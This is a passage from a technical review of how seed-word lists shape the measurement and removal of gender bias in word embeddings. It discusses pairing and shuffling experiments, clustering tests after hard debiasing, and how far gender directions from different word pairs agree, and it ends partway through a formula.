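Seed words can also define a concept imprecisely. Antoniak and Mimno found *mom*, *mum* and *nanny* in a published set for domestic work. A researcher who uses that set to test whether a text associates women with housework will find an association partly because *mom* is a female word. A set for ugliness included *fat*, *bald* and *wrinkled*, so a researcher using it would count prejudice against fat or old people as a fact about ugliness. The unpleasant words that Caliskan-Islam's team borrowed from psychology include *cancer*, *jail* and *poverty*, which some texts may mention more often with certain groups for reasons other than dislike.

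Lists of gendered words also carry their makers' assumptions. *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (Görge, Gannamaneni et al., 2025) points to lists that give *nurse* as a word for women and to one that includes the pair *cow–bull*. If *nurse* were a seed word in hard debiasing, the gender direction would include part of a stereotype, and the method would treat that stereotype as the meaning of gender.

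Other problems are linguistic. Antoniak and Mimno draw on earlier studies for most of these:

- **Frequency.** WEAT needs paired seed words that occur about equally often, and changes to the training text have a larger effect on measurements that involve rare words.
- **Part of speech and word class.** Names and pronouns can produce different directions, and sometimes the direction represents age when the researcher wanted gender.
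- **Set size.** Adding more pairs brings small improvements.

They tested how the similarity between the two sets affects the result. To control for frequency and part of speech, they generated artificial sets, each made of a random word and its four nearest neighbours. They then paired the sets and computed the first principal component of the differences. For nouns in the Wikipedia collection, the more alike two sets were, the less variance the first component explained (correlation −0.67).

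Two published seed lists represent Black and white people in different ways. One uses first names. The other uses roles that are racial stereotypes, with *slave*, *musician*, *runner*, *criminal* and *homeless* for Black people and *manager*, *executive*, *redneck*, *hillbilly*, *leader* and *farmer* for white people. The two sets of names are more alike than the two sets of roles, and their first component explains less variance. Someone who chose seed words by explained variance alone would therefore tend to choose the stereotypes.

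Antoniak and Mimno also measured what they call coherence. They take the direction from the average of one set to the average of the other and rank the whole vocabulary along it. If R₁ and R₂ are the mean ranks of the words in the two sets, then

Coherence = |R₁ − R₂|, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1

A high score means that much of the vocabulary lies between the two sets. Here are some results for published lists in the Wikipedia collection:

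| First set | Second set | Coherence |
|---|---|---|
| *executive*, *management*, *professional*… | *home*, *parents*, *children*… | 0.933 |
| *sister*, *mother*, *aunt*… | *brother*, *father*, *uncle*… | 0.909 |
| *countrywoman*, *sororal*, *witches*… | *countryman*, *fraternal*, *wizards*… | 0.375 |
| "Black" surnames: *harris*, *robinson*, *howard*… | "White" surnames: *harris*, *nelson*, *robinson*… | 0.050 |

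The last row is easy to explain because 19 of the 20 surnames are on both lists. The second and third rows matter more for gender debiasing. Researchers had published both of these lists as definitions of female and male, but one separates the vocabulary far better than the other. The weaker list contains many rare words, including *sororal*, *andropause* and *brideprice*, and such words tend to have unreliable vectors. This probably explains part of the gap. The list also pairs *governesses* with *governors* and *spinster* with *bachelor*. These words differ in status and connotation as well as gender, so a direction computed from such pairs would include those differences.

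### Re-pairing the same words

Antoniak and Mimno ran the experiment most relevant to debiasing. They took the ten seed pairs of Bolukbasi and colleagues and shuffled them, so that *woman* was paired with *his*, *daughter* with *he* and *herself* with *man*. The seed words stayed the same, and every pair still had one female and one male word.

The first component dominated with the original pairs, as it had in 2016, but no single component dominated with the shuffled pairs. The explained variance still fell more steeply from one component to the next for the shuffled pairs than for random words, so the shuffled pairs kept some common structure. But their first component no longer clearly separated female from male words. In the New York Times embedding, the words at one end included *son*, *father*, *mother* and *aunt*.

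Some algebra explains this. Suppose the two words in a proper pair share some content cᵢ (being a pronoun, say, or a kinship term) and differ only in gender. The female word is then cᵢ + ag and the male word is cᵢ − ag, where g is the gender direction. In the original order every difference is 2ag, so all of them point the same way. If the female word of pair i goes with the male word of pair j, the difference becomes

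2ag + (cᵢ − cⱼ)

The content no longer cancels. Principal component analysis finds the direction with the largest sum of squares, and if the content differences are large enough, that direction is no longer g.

In a simple two-dimensional example, the first coordinate is gender and the second is positive for pronouns and negative for kinship terms. The words are *she* (1, 2), *he* (−1, 2), *mother* (1, −2) and *father* (−1, −2). If *she* is paired with *he* and *mother* with *father*, both differences are (2, 0), so the first principal component is gender. If *she* is instead paired with *father* and *mother* with *he*, the differences are (2, 4) and (2, −4). Their squares sum to 8 along the gender coordinate and 32 along the other, so the first principal component is pronoun versus kinship and explains 80% of the variance.

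Projecting out this component would leave the gender of all four words untouched and erase the difference between *she* and *mother*. The component would still pass the Responsibly library's check, because it explains 80% of the variance, well above the required half. Ten pairs contain more kinds of content, which is presumably why the variance in the real experiment was spread over several components.

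Shuffling had a different effect on the social class pairs. The original pairs included *richest–poorest*, *affluent–impoverished* and *luxury–cheap*. Shuffling paired *luxury* with *poorest* and *affluent* with *cheap*, and the first component then explained more variance. Some lists without natural pairs, such as pleasant and unpleasant words, also gave different results when shuffled, but shuffling lists of names made no significant difference.

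Antoniak and Mimno list only one shuffled order for each variance test, and their error bars show variation across the 20 embeddings, so the experiment doesn't show how much the results vary between shuffles. The shuffled gender list also left *mother–father* and *female–male* paired, which should make the effect smaller than it would be with a complete shuffle.

For hard debiasing, the class result is more worrying than the gender one, because nobody is likely to pair *daughter* with *he* by mistake. Bolukbasi and colleagues took a dominant first component as evidence that their pairs had captured gender, but the class pairs show that a less sensible list can produce a larger first component than a sensible one. A programmer therefore can't judge from the component's size whether it represents the intended concept, and has to look at which words lie at its ends.

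Computing the gender direction as the difference between the average female vector and the average male vector removes the dependence on pairing. The result is the same however the words are paired, because each word still appears exactly once. This method doesn't correct for badly chosen words, and it doesn't help with equalizing, which adjusts the two words of each pair and so still depends on the pairing.

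### The reproduction

Van der Togt, Tiyavorabun and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Badder Seeds*, repeated the whole study. The original code wasn't public, so they rewrote it from the description and a long email exchange with Antoniak. They trained 20 embeddings on each of the same four collections and checked the sources of the seed sets against the 18 papers.

Most of the results held up. Different female word sets again gave very different measurements. The original gender pairs again had a dominant first component and the shuffled ones did not, though in some cases a shuffled list again explained more variance than the original. In the shuffled version, *she* and *his* were next to each other at the same end of the direction. The second component of the shuffled pairs had gendered words such as *her* at one end. This fits the algebra above, since shuffling can push the gender information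 out of the first component without destroying it.

The main difference concerned the similarity of the two sets. In the Wikipedia and New York Times collections, van der Togt and colleagues found the same negative relationship between similarity and explained variance, but in the two Goodreads collections it was almost absent or slightly positive. More similar sets had lower coherence in all four collections. The two lists about race also changed position from one collection to another, so the advantage of the stereotyped roles over the names may not be general.

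They couldn't match the original vocabulary sizes either. For Wikipedia they counted 228,318 different words, while the original paper reported 546,828, and their figure is closer to the dataset's official statistics. The discrepancy doesn't seem to have affected the main conclusions.

With the correctly paired seed words, the words closest to the male end in the New York Times embedding were *pitcher*, *his*, *himself*, *harvey* and *catcher*. At the female end, *food*, *pregnant* and *water* all lay further out than *she*. Van der Togt and colleagues regarded this as a good split between male and female terms, but much of it reflects baseball. The articles date from the first months of a baseball season, and in a collection this small, men and baseball appear together often enough for the seed words to pick up both. Even though nothing is wrong with the list, projecting out this direction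 would alter *catcher* and *food* along with *nurse*.

The same reproduction suggests the type of seed word matters for gender. In the New York Times embedding, pronouns and kinship terms had a coherence of 0.968, while male and female first names (*John* and *Paul* against *Amy* and *Joan*) had a coherence of only 0.093.

### Which findings carry over to debiasing

Of these findings, the pairing result applies most directly to hard debiasing, which computes the same component from the same kind of pairs. If the component is wrong, the subtraction removes the wrong thing. The problems of definition also apply. A seed pair that mixes gender with status or age gives a direction that mixes them, whether a researcher measures along that direction or removes it. The exempt list and the equality pairs can contain their makers' assumptions for the same reason, though neither paper tested them.

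The variation in how unpleasant female words appear concerns the tests that researchers run on an embedding. It is a reason to distrust a single before-and-after score, but it is little evidence about the subtraction itself. Du, Fang and Nguyen (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures*, examined how consistent such tests are across word choices, scoring rules and the random numbers that start the training program. With language models, researchers must also choose the template sentences that hold the seed words and the method of extracting a vector for each word, as *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021) notes.

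The small collections make the results harder to apply. Debiasing usually starts from an embedding trained on billions of words, where baseball would have less influence. But Antoniak and Mimno found similar instability when they repeated the shuffling test on the Google News embedding, so size alone doesn't solve the problem. Neither they nor the Amsterdam team debiased an embedding, so their papers show that a list can change the direction, but not how much more stereotype a poor list would leave behind. The ten original pairs, in their original order, performed well in the shuffling tests.

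Mistakes are also harder to undo in debiasing than in measurement. A scholar who doubts a measurement can repeat it with another list, but someone who downloads only the debiased vectors can't recover what the subtraction removed.

### Documenting and testing a list

Antoniak and Mimno don't recommend abandoning seed words. They think that seeds can be useful and are "probably unavoidable", since a computer needs some words to connect a concept such as gender with a text. They ask researchers to do four things:

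1. Trace where the words came from, and consider the risks of that source.
2. Check frequency, part of speech, the similarity of the two sets and the effect of changing the pairs.
3. Repeat the measurement with alternative lists for the same concept.
4. Publish every list in full, with a definition of the concept and the reasons for the choice.

The fourth request came from their experience collecting the 178 sets, when they found lists buried in program code and projects whose documents contradicted each other. For one paper, they couldn't find the full list. They published their collection, and van der Togt and colleagues added annotations that record which words belong together, along with a software package for testing new lists.

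Some recent projects use language models to draft word lists. In *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts*, Xiao and Li (2026) sought a direction for grammatical gender in Spanish and French that they could remove without affecting the difference between an actor and an actress. They asked GPT-5.3-mini for common inanimate nouns, kept those with at least ten usable sentences on Wikipedia, and then removed people, animals, names and nouns of unstable gender by hand, which left almost 6,000 nouns in each language. They tested the result on a separate list of 100 occupation pairs, which avoids the circularity of testing with the words that defined the direction.

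A language model may bring its own stereotypes to the task. Görge and colleagues try to limit this by giving the model narrow subtasks with rules and examples, then having people validate the results. For languages with fewer resources, people still do most of the work. *BhashaKritika* (2025), a project that generates training text for Indian languages, uses hand-curated sets of about 18 to 20 words for each language, covering caste and region as well as gender.

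Other researchers try to remove human choice from word selection. *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026) describes a procedure that picks stereotyped words from a language model's embedding space to avoid preconceived ideas about which words are stereotyped. It checks whether the selected words are gendered by comparing them with *male* and *man* on one side and *female* and *woman* on the other. The check therefore still depends on four words that a person chose.

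The most thorough recent audit is Guilbeault and Desikan's *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models* (2026), which studied whether words with male associations tend to be more abstract, first in English and then in other languages. The English seeds included *he–she* and *him–her*, but in Dutch *zij* means both "she" and "they", and *haar* means both "her" and "hair". Guilbeault and Desikan therefore chose five unambiguous pairs, such as the Dutch for *father–mother*, before looking at any results.

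With those five pairs, more masculine Dutch words tended to be more abstract (a correlation of −0.268 between masculinity and concreteness). With a set that included the pronouns, the correlation was +0.217, which would have supported the opposite conclusion. The "female" end of the *hij–zij* direction consisted of words that aren't feminine, including the Dutch for *we*, *their* and *jointly*.

Guilbeault and Desikan recommend checking seed words for such ambiguity and reading the words at both ends of the direction. They also left out each of the five pairs in turn, and the correlation stayed negative every time, although some pairs reversed it when used alone. They confirmed that the direction put the male word on the male side in all 27 gendered pairs they hadn't used as seeds. For research that spans several years, *Measuring Psychological Constructs from Social Media Text* (2026) adds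 a check on whether the direction and the order of the seed words along it are stable over time.

These checks would catch an ambiguous pronoun or a direction that contains many baseball terms. They are less likely to catch a reductive definition of gender, because the test pairs, such as *king–queen* and *actor–actress*, are based on the same binary idea of gender as the seeds.

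## The case that projection leaves bias behind whichever list is used

The objections so far concern badly chosen words, but *Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) raises one that also applies to well-chosen words. It argues that removing the gender direction mostly hides the bias, because bias also lies in which neutral words are close to each other. After hard debiasing, *nurse* is no closer to *she* than to *he*, but it can still be close to *receptionist*, *caregiver* and *teacher*.

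In "Lipstick on a Pig" (2019), Gonen and Goldberg worry less about stereotyped analogies than about programs that learn from the groupings of gender-stereotyped words that remain after projection. For example, a program that learns to screen résumés from a biased set of past résumés could come to prefer words typical of men's résumés, and extend that preference to similar words, without using any explicitly gendered words.

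### Recovering gender from debiased vectors

Gonen and Goldberg tested the Google News vectors that the 2016 team had published after hard debiasing, and GN-GloVe, vectors whose makers tried to keep them gender-neutral from the start of training. They discarded the words each team had listed as gendered, which left 26,189 words in the first set and 47,698 in the second. They scored every remaining word by its inner product with *he* − *she* in the ordinary, biased version of each set.

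For the clustering experiment, they took the 500 most female and the 500 most male words by this score. The k-means algorithm divided these words' debiased vectors into two groups by proximity, without using the gender labels. If debiasing had removed the bias, the groups would match the original labels about half the time. After hard debiasing they matched 92.5% of the time, compared with 99.9% before.

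Gonen and Goldberg's other main experiment tested whether a classifier could learn the gender of some words and generalize to others. They took the 5,000 most biased words, half male-biased and half female-biased, then trained the classifier (a support vector machine that can draw curved boundaries) on a random 1,000 and tested it on the other 4,000. Its accuracy was 98.25% before hard debiasing and 88.88% after. They also correlated each word's original bias with its share of male-biased neighbours, the test that Vargas and Cotterell later used.

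| Test | Google News | After hard debiasing | Ordinary GloVe | GN-GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering, 1,000 words | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Classifier, 4,000 words | 98.25% | 88.88% | 98.65% | 96.53% |
| Neighbour correlation, all words | 0.741 | 0.686 | 0.773 | 0.736 |
| Neighbour correlation, professions | 0.747 | 0.606 | 0.820 | 0.792 |

They also repeated WEAT's three gender tests, using first names throughout to avoid the words that hard debiasing equalizes. All three associations remained statistically significant after hard debiasing, though the association between science and men's names was only barely significant (p = 0.0467).

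The clustering result also holds in Dutch for two of the three sets of word vectors tested in *Evaluating Bias In Dutch Word Embeddings* (2020). Clustering accuracy for those two was still 99.9% or higher after hard debiasing. The third set, made with the program FastText, went from 61.1% to 60.5%, so its most biased words hardly clustered by gender even before debiasing.

### How GN-GloVe works

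Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Gender-Neutral Word Embeddings*, wanted to avoid subtracting anything afterwards. Their method confines gender to the last coordinate of each vector during training, so that a user can keep that coordinate or drop it. It minimizes

J = J_G + 0.8 J_D + 0.8 J_E

J_G is the usual error of GloVe, a program that fits inner products of vectors to the logarithms of co-occurrence counts. J_D shrinks as male and female seed words move apart in the last coordinate. J_E is the sum of (v·w)² over the neutral words, where w is a word's vector without its last coordinate and v is the average male–female difference over a list of pairs. The program recalculates v at the start of each pass through the data.

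GN-GloVe needs seed words, pairs and a division of the vocabulary into gendered and neutral words, much like hard debiasing. Zhao and colleagues reported that the average gender component of occupation words was 0.080 in ordinary GloVe, 0.052 in GN-GloVe and 0.019 after hard debiasing. GN-GloVe removed only about a third of this component, so it's less surprising that a classifier could still recover gender from its vectors.

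Hard debiasing reduced gender bias in coreference resolution, the task of working out which noun a pronoun refers to. The WinoBias test compares a program's scores on sentences that fit an occupational stereotype with its scores on sentences that contradict it. With ordinary GloVe, a coreference program scored 30.2 points higher on the stereotyped sentences. The gap was 20.5 points with GN-GloVe, 16.1 with GN-GloVe without its last coordinate, and 15.7 with hard debiasing.

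### Why the clusters survive

The gender direction contributes little to the similarity of two words. Let w and v have length 1 and gender components a and b. After neutralizing, their cosine is

cos(w′, v′) = (w·v − ab) / √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

For two occupation words with the average component of 0.08, ab is 0.0064, so removing it hardly changes anything.

Strongly gendered words also keep much of their grouping. Suppose, using invented numbers, that *nurse* and *receptionist* both have a component of 0.3 towards female and a cosine of 0.5, while *captain* has a component of 0.3 towards male and a cosine of 0.1 with *nurse*. Neutralizing lowers the cosine between *nurse* and *receptionist* to 0.45 and raises the cosine between *nurse* and *captain* to 0.21. *Nurse* is still much closer to *receptionist* than to *captain*, because most of the similarity from their shared contexts lies in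 the other 299 dimensions.

Removing the gender direction can also leave a gap between groups of words. Let d be the difference between the average vectors of the female-biased and male-biased words, and let θ be the angle between d and the gender direction. After the projection, and before any rescaling, the gap has length ‖d‖ sin θ. If θ is 60 degrees, 87% of the original gap remains.

This suggests that some of the clustering comes from removing the wrong direction, and Du and Joseph (2020), in *MDR Cluster-Debias*, found evidence for that. They removed the first principal component of 2,000 word vectors, made up of the 1,000 nearest neighbours of *he* and the 1,000 nearest neighbours of *she*. The clusters then matched gender only 53% of the time, although a non-linear classifier still predicted gender with 80% accuracy.

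Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, removed the direction between the average vectors of 7,500 male-biased and 7,500 female-biased words. This single projection makes the two averages equal, and in their experiment a linear classifier could no longer separate the groups. A non-linear classifier was still right 81.6% of the time. One projection can therefore remove much more gender information than Gonen and Goldberg's results suggest if it is computed from thousands of biased words instead of ten seed pairs, but some remains.

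### Are these really gender clusters?

Gonen and Goldberg chose and labelled their words by projecting them onto *he* − *she*, so their experiments also rely on one seed pair. *It's All in the Name* (Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues, 2019) repeated both tests with a direction computed from 23 pairs of family words. Hard debiasing still failed to break up the clusters, so the result doesn't depend on that pair.

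It's harder to rule out that the words cluster by topic. The most male words in the Google News vectors included *rookie*, *training camp* and *journeyman*, with *teammates* and *knee surgery* further down the list. The most female included *petite*, *bra*, *breastfeeding* and *diets*. K-means would probably separate sports words from words about bodies and clothes even if the vectors held no information about gender. The list of female words also contained *mums*, which is gendered by definition and should have been exempt.

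A useful control would be to pick the extreme words along a direction unrelated to gender, remove that direction and see whether the words still cluster. Gonen and Goldberg don't report such a control. Hall Maudslay and colleagues concede that an association between *engineer* and *car* may have little to do with gender, even if both words are stereotypically male, and that debiasing shouldn't remove it. *Null It Out* (2020) makes a similar point about *chemist*, which a neighbour-based measure may count as male simply because it is close to other science words.

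Better evidence comes from words that nobody selected by projection. *Second Order WinoBias (SoWinoBias) Test Set for Latent Gender Bias Detection* (Dawkins, 2021) took stereotyped occupations from US labour statistics and human judgements, and female-stereotyped adjectives such as *lovely* and *hysterical* from earlier research on language. In ordinary GloVe vectors, the adjectives were closer to words like *she* and *woman* than to *he* and *man*, by an average cosine difference of 0.069. Hard debiasing reduced this difference to zero. The adjectives were also closer to female-stereotyped occupations than to male-stereotyped ones, by 0.064, and hard debiasing reduced that difference only to 0.047.

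This is the pattern Gonen and Goldberg described, measured without clustering. The remaining bias can also affect programs that use the vectors. Dawkins tested a coreference program on sentences with no gendered words, such as "The doctor liked the nurse because they were beautiful". It was right 64.2% of the time when the answer fitted the stereotype and 46.8% when it didn't, a gap of 17.4 points. Hard debiasing narrowed the gap only to 14.3 points. The program also used context-dependent vectors, which Dawkins did not debias, so some of the remaining gap may come from those.

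### Attempts to lower the clustering score

The best-known repair is Double-Hard Debias, by Wang, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Double-Hard Debias*. They suspected that word frequency distorts the gender direction, so their method removes one extra direction before hard debiasing. It works as follows:

1. Centre all the vectors and compute their principal components.
2. Remove one component from the 500 most female and 500 most male words, apply hard debiasing and run k-means.
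3. Repeat this for each candidate component, and record how well the clusters match gender.
4. Choose the component whose removal gives the lowest match, remove it from the whole vocabulary and apply hard debiasing.

The procedure picked the second principal component for GloVe and the eighth for word2vec. Clustering accuracy on the 1,000 words in GloVe was 62.1% after hard debiasing and 55.5% after Double-Hard Debias. The corresponding figures for word2vec were 74.3% and 52.3%.

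These figures are less impressive than they look, because the method chooses the extra direction using the same score that the test reports. On WEAT's career and family test, which was not used to choose the direction, the effect size barely changed, from 1.55 after hard debiasing to 1.53 after the new method. But the extra step did reduce the WinoBias gap, which it wasn't tuned for either, from 19.7 to 7.7 points.

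Other researchers tried more elaborate methods. Shin, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Neutralizing Gender Bias in Word Embeddings with Latent Disentanglement and Counterfactual Generation*, trained a neural network to split each vector into a gender part and a remainder. They then generated a version of each word with the opposite gender and took the midpoint of the two. This gave the lowest clustering accuracy of the methods they compared, on words again chosen by *he* − *she*. *Word Embeddings via Causal Inference* (2021) describes a statistical correction that gave a clustering accuracy of 79.1%, only slightly below the 80.5% after hard debiasing. With the gradient-based projections of *Shielded Representations* (2023), the neighbour correlation for professions fell from 0.852 to 0.598, still a substantial correlation.

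Part of the difficulty is that the clustering score varies a lot between studies of the same method:

| Study | Vectors | Before | After hard debiasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gonen and Goldberg | word2vec | 99.9% | 92.5% |
| Wang and colleagues | word2vec | 99.3% | 74.3% |
| Wang and colleagues | GloVe | 100% | 62.1% |
| *Word Embeddings via Causal Inference* | GloVe | 100% | 80.5% |
| Dawkins | GloVe | 99.8% | 79.0% |

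All three GloVe results come from Wikipedia vectors with a vocabulary of 322,636 words, but Dawkins clustered 1,500 words instead of 1,000, and Wang and colleagues didn't rescale the vectors to length 1 first. These differences may account for some of the spread in the results, so a method that beats another paper's published figure by ten points may not be an improvement. Du and Joseph, for example, compared their 53% in GloVe with the 92.5% that Gonen and Goldberg had measured in word2vec.

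A low score on clustering or classification tests doesn't guarantee less bias in an application. In Dawkins's experiment, the vectors from *Null It Out*, which uses labelled words to learn which directions to remove, clustered by gender only 57.1% of the time. But they produced a gap of 22.4 points on sentences without gendered words, wider than with no debiasing. Du and Joseph got both clustering and classification close to chance by reshaping the whole space before removing their gender direction. But their WinoBias gap was 13.9 points, hardly better than the 14.4 for hard debiasing, and the accuracy of a program that used the vectors to judge film reviews fell from 80.9% to 68.5%.

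### Whether a longer list would help

Ethayarajh and colleagues' guarantee covers only the listed pairs. In defense of projection, they suggested that this limit may explain why words still cluster after debiasing with a handful of pairs. If so, the remedy would be to list more pairs and remove every difference between the words in each pair.

*Null It Out* tests the second half of that remedy. Removing all ten differences between the original seed pairs, instead of only their main component, still let a linear classifier identify a word's original gender bias 80.7% of the time. Removing ten directions learned from labelled words reduced this to 54.4%. Both methods removed ten directions, so the difference in accuracy comes from which directions they removed.

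Hall Maudslay and colleagues extended the list of equality pairs by adding 5,000 first names, matched into female–male pairs. A measure of how well word clusters matched gender fell by 11% in vectors trained on news and by 1% in vectors trained on Wikipedia. This is a weak test of longer lists, because equalizing moves the names but not the neutral words. They also tried using the pairs to swap names and other gendered words in half of the training documents, then training new vectors. With this method, the measure fell by 58% for news and 39% for Wikipedia, but a classifier still recovered the original gender of 88.9% of the Wikipedia words.

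These experiments can't test every possible list, so they don't prove that projection always leaves bias behind. The geometry gives a more general reason to expect that it does. Seed pairs capture how *she* differs from *he* or *mother* from *father*, whereas *nurse* and *receptionist* are similar for many other reasons, some of them stereotyped and some not. A better list can make the subtraction more accurate and protect the right words, but it can't remove all the bias if much of the stereotype lies outside the directions that gendered pairs define.

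## How far the gender direction depends on the chosen pairs

Two sensible lists of pairs can give different gender directions, and removing one direction leaves part of the other in place. The directions from single pairs such as *she–he* and *woman–man* differ enough that the same profession often leans male on one and female on the other. Directions from lists of ten pairs should be much more alike. The few researchers who debiased with several lists found that the results differed less than the differences between single pairs would suggest.

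### What removing one direction does to another

Let g₁ and g₂ be the directions of length 1 that two lists produce. Subtracting a word w's component along g₁ gives a new vector w′, whose component along g₂ is

w′·g₂ = w·g₂ − (w·g₁)(g₁·g₂)

If the two directions are the same, g₁·g₂ is 1 and nothing remains. If they are at right angles, g₁·g₂ is 0 and debiasing with the first list has no effect on the second component. (Hard debiasing then rescales w′ to length 1, which makes the remaining component slightly larger but doesn't change its sign.)

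When two word lists give gender directions that are neither parallel nor perpendicular, removing the first direction from a word's vector can make the word more biased by the second list. Take g₁ = (1, 0) and g₂ = (0.6, 0.8), which are 53 degrees apart, with female on the positive side and all other coordinates zero. Suppose a word's first two coordinates are (0.2, −0.3). Its component along g₁ is 0.2, so it is slightly female by the first list. Its component along g₂ is 0.6 × 0.2 − 0.8 × 0.3 = −0.12, so it is slightly male by the second. Removing g₁ leaves (0, −0.3), and the component along g₂ becomes −0.24. The word is now neutral by the first list but twice as male as before by the second.

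This happens because the word's female component along g₁ was offsetting part of its male component along g₂. Where the lists agree, as for a word at (0.2, 0.1), which has a component of 0.2 along both directions, removing g₁ lowers the component along g₂ to 0.08.

If word vectors were spread evenly in all directions, removing g₁ in this example would shrink the typical component along g₂ by 20% but enlarge the component for about 39% of words. Real vectors aren't spread evenly, so these figures are only a guide. They do show that removing one list's direction can reduce the average bias measured with another list while increasing it for many individual words.

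### Whether single pairs agree about a profession

Zhang, Sneyd and Stevenson (2020), in *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings*, tested how much the choice of pair matters in the Google News embedding. They scored 320 professions with each of the ten pairs from Bolukbasi and colleagues separately. If every pair represented gender reliably, a profession would seldom switch between male and female when the pair changed.

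The comparison covered four measures of bias, which were direct bias, the word association used in WEAT, RIPA and the neighbour measure. With only one pair, direct bias and word association are identical, because both are the difference between a word's cosines with the two members of the pair. RIPA is the inner product of a word's vector with the pair's direction, and it keeps the word vectors at their original lengths. The neighbour measure takes a word's 100 nearest neighbours among 26,145 gender-neutral words and subtracts the share that lean male from the share that lean female.

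Zhang and colleagues treated each pair as an annotator who labels every profession male or female. They measured agreement between the annotators with kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Across the ten pairs, it was 0.45 for the cosine difference, 0.42 for RIPA and 0.29 for the neighbour measure. If male and female labels are about equally common, these values mean that two pairs typically agree on 65–73% of professions, compared with 50% by chance.

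Only about a quarter of the professions got the same label from all ten pairs with the cosine difference or RIPA, and fewer than 15% did with the neighbour measure. With RIPA, *surgeon* is labelled male using the pair *she–he* and female using *woman–man*.

A change of label may mean little if the score was close to zero, so Zhang and colleagues also measured how much the scores changed. They first scored about 48,000 common words with all ten pairs to find each measure's standard deviation. When they changed the pair, a profession's score moved by more than one standard deviation 66% of the time with RIPA, 69% with the cosine difference and 71% with the neighbour measure.

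These percentages exaggerate the disagreement between pairs, and the changes of label are better evidence of it. Two scores drawn at random from a normal distribution differ by more than one standard deviation 48% of the time, so disagreement between pairs can't alone produce a rate of about 70%. Professions probably have more widely spread gender scores than ordinary words, which makes differences of more than one standard deviation more common among them.

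Ethayarajh and colleagues expected that replacing *man–woman* with *king–queen* would have a negligible effect on RIPA. In the Google News embedding, this replacement changed the label of 91 of the 320 professions, or 28%. Their expectation follows from the theory if the two pairs form an exact analogy, but real pairs form only rough analogies.

The angles between the pairs' difference vectors account for much of the disagreement. Across the ten pairs, the average cosine between two difference vectors was 0.5, which corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees. This is high for word vectors, since differences between random words had an average cosine of 0.00 and a standard deviation of 0.09. But if words were spread evenly in all directions, two gender directions 60 degrees apart would still assign opposite genders to a third of them. Pairs with more similar difference vectors also assigned the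 same gender to more of the professions.

### Capital letters, plurals and words with a known gender

The Google News embedding has separate vectors for *she* and *She*, and for *surgeon* and *surgeons*. Changing a capital letter or adding an *s* shouldn't change a profession's gender stereotype, so Zhang and colleagues used these variants as a further check. They also tested whether each measure could identify words whose gender is known or widely agreed on.

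| Test (kappa, averaged over the ten pairs) | Cosine difference | RIPA | Neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair in lower case and capitalized | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| Profession in singular and plural | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| Profession in lower case and capitalized | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Profession in lower case and all capitals | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| Male and female animal names | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
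| Stereotyped personality traits | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.18 |

With *she–he* and the cosine difference, *surgeon* was classed as male and *surgeons* as female. Capitalizing *she–he* had a fairly small effect (kappa of 0.80 with RIPA), but agreement between *gal–guy* and *Gal–Guy* was almost nil, at 0.03 to 0.10. *Guy* and *Gal* are also first names, which may explain the low agreement. Lower-casing the words in one project but not in another could therefore produce different directions from what looks like the same list.

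The animal test used 13 pairs such as *hen–rooster*. Some errors can be explained by ambiguity, since *lion* can mean a male lion or any lion. The traits came from the Bem Sex Role Inventory, a 1974 questionnaire that lists traits people considered desirable in men or in women, such as *assertive* and *compassionate*. The choice of pair strongly affected the trait results. *Mother–father* reached a kappa of about 0.45 on all three measures, while *woman–man* was close to zero. With *woman–man*, the neighbour measure classified *compassionate* as male and *compassionately* as female.

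The trait results don't prove that the pairs fail to capture gender, because the questionnaire was almost 50 years old when Zhang and colleagues used it, and news articles may not contain the same stereotypes. The animal results are harder to dismiss, because *hen* and *rooster* have a gender by definition. Someone choosing word pairs to study a particular kind of stereotype can't assume that the most obvious pair will detect it.

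The choice of pair also mattered more than the choice between the two most similar formulas, RIPA and the cosine difference. With the pair held fixed, these two agreed on the professions with an average kappa of 0.83. Each had a kappa below 0.5 with the neighbour measure.

### The *homemaker* analogy

Zhang and colleagues also dispute the best-known evidence of gender bias in word embeddings, the analogy "man is to computer programmer as woman is to homemaker". The standard way to complete such an analogy is to find the word closest to

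*computer programmer* − *man* + *woman*

*Man* and *woman* have a cosine of 0.77, and each is the other's nearest neighbour. The more similar they are, the more they cancel in the calculation *computer programmer* − *man* + *woman*, and the closer the result is to *computer programmer*. The program can't return any of these three terms, so it tends to return a word similar to *computer programmer*. *Homemaker* and *computer programmer* have a cosine of 0.50, compared with an average of 0.13 for random words.

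To show that the effect has nothing to do with gender, they asked the program "man is to apple as woman is to what?" and got *apples*. They then took 550 word pairs unrelated to gender from a standard analogy test and asked the same question about the first word of each pair. The program answered with the second word 22% of the time, and 76% of the time when that word was a plural.

This is a good reason not to treat one striking analogy as proof of bias. But the similarity of *man* and *woman* explains only why the answer is near *computer programmer*, and many other words are near it too. With vectors of length 1 and a cosine of 0.77, *woman* − *man* has a length of 0.68, which is large enough to affect which of those words is returned. Zhang and colleagues attribute the similarity of *homemaker* and *computer programmer* to noise, since neither is a common term, but they don't test this.

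Zhang and colleagues make the same objection to the program that generated analogies for the 2016 study, because it accepted only pairs of fairly similar words. But the program's ranking of those pairs still contains information about gender, though it depends on the single word pair *she* − *he*. Zhang and colleagues claim only that these methods are poor at finding bias, not that embeddings are free of it.

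### What averaging over ten pairs achieves

Hard debiasing combines ten pairs, so the disagreement between single pairs overstates its problem. How much the combination helps depends on whether the pairs' errors are independent. Suppose each pair's difference vector is the true gender direction plus some error of its own, and the errors are unrelated to each other. If the average cosine between pairs is r, the expected cosine between the averages of two separate lists of n pairs is about

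n r / (1 + (n − 1) r)

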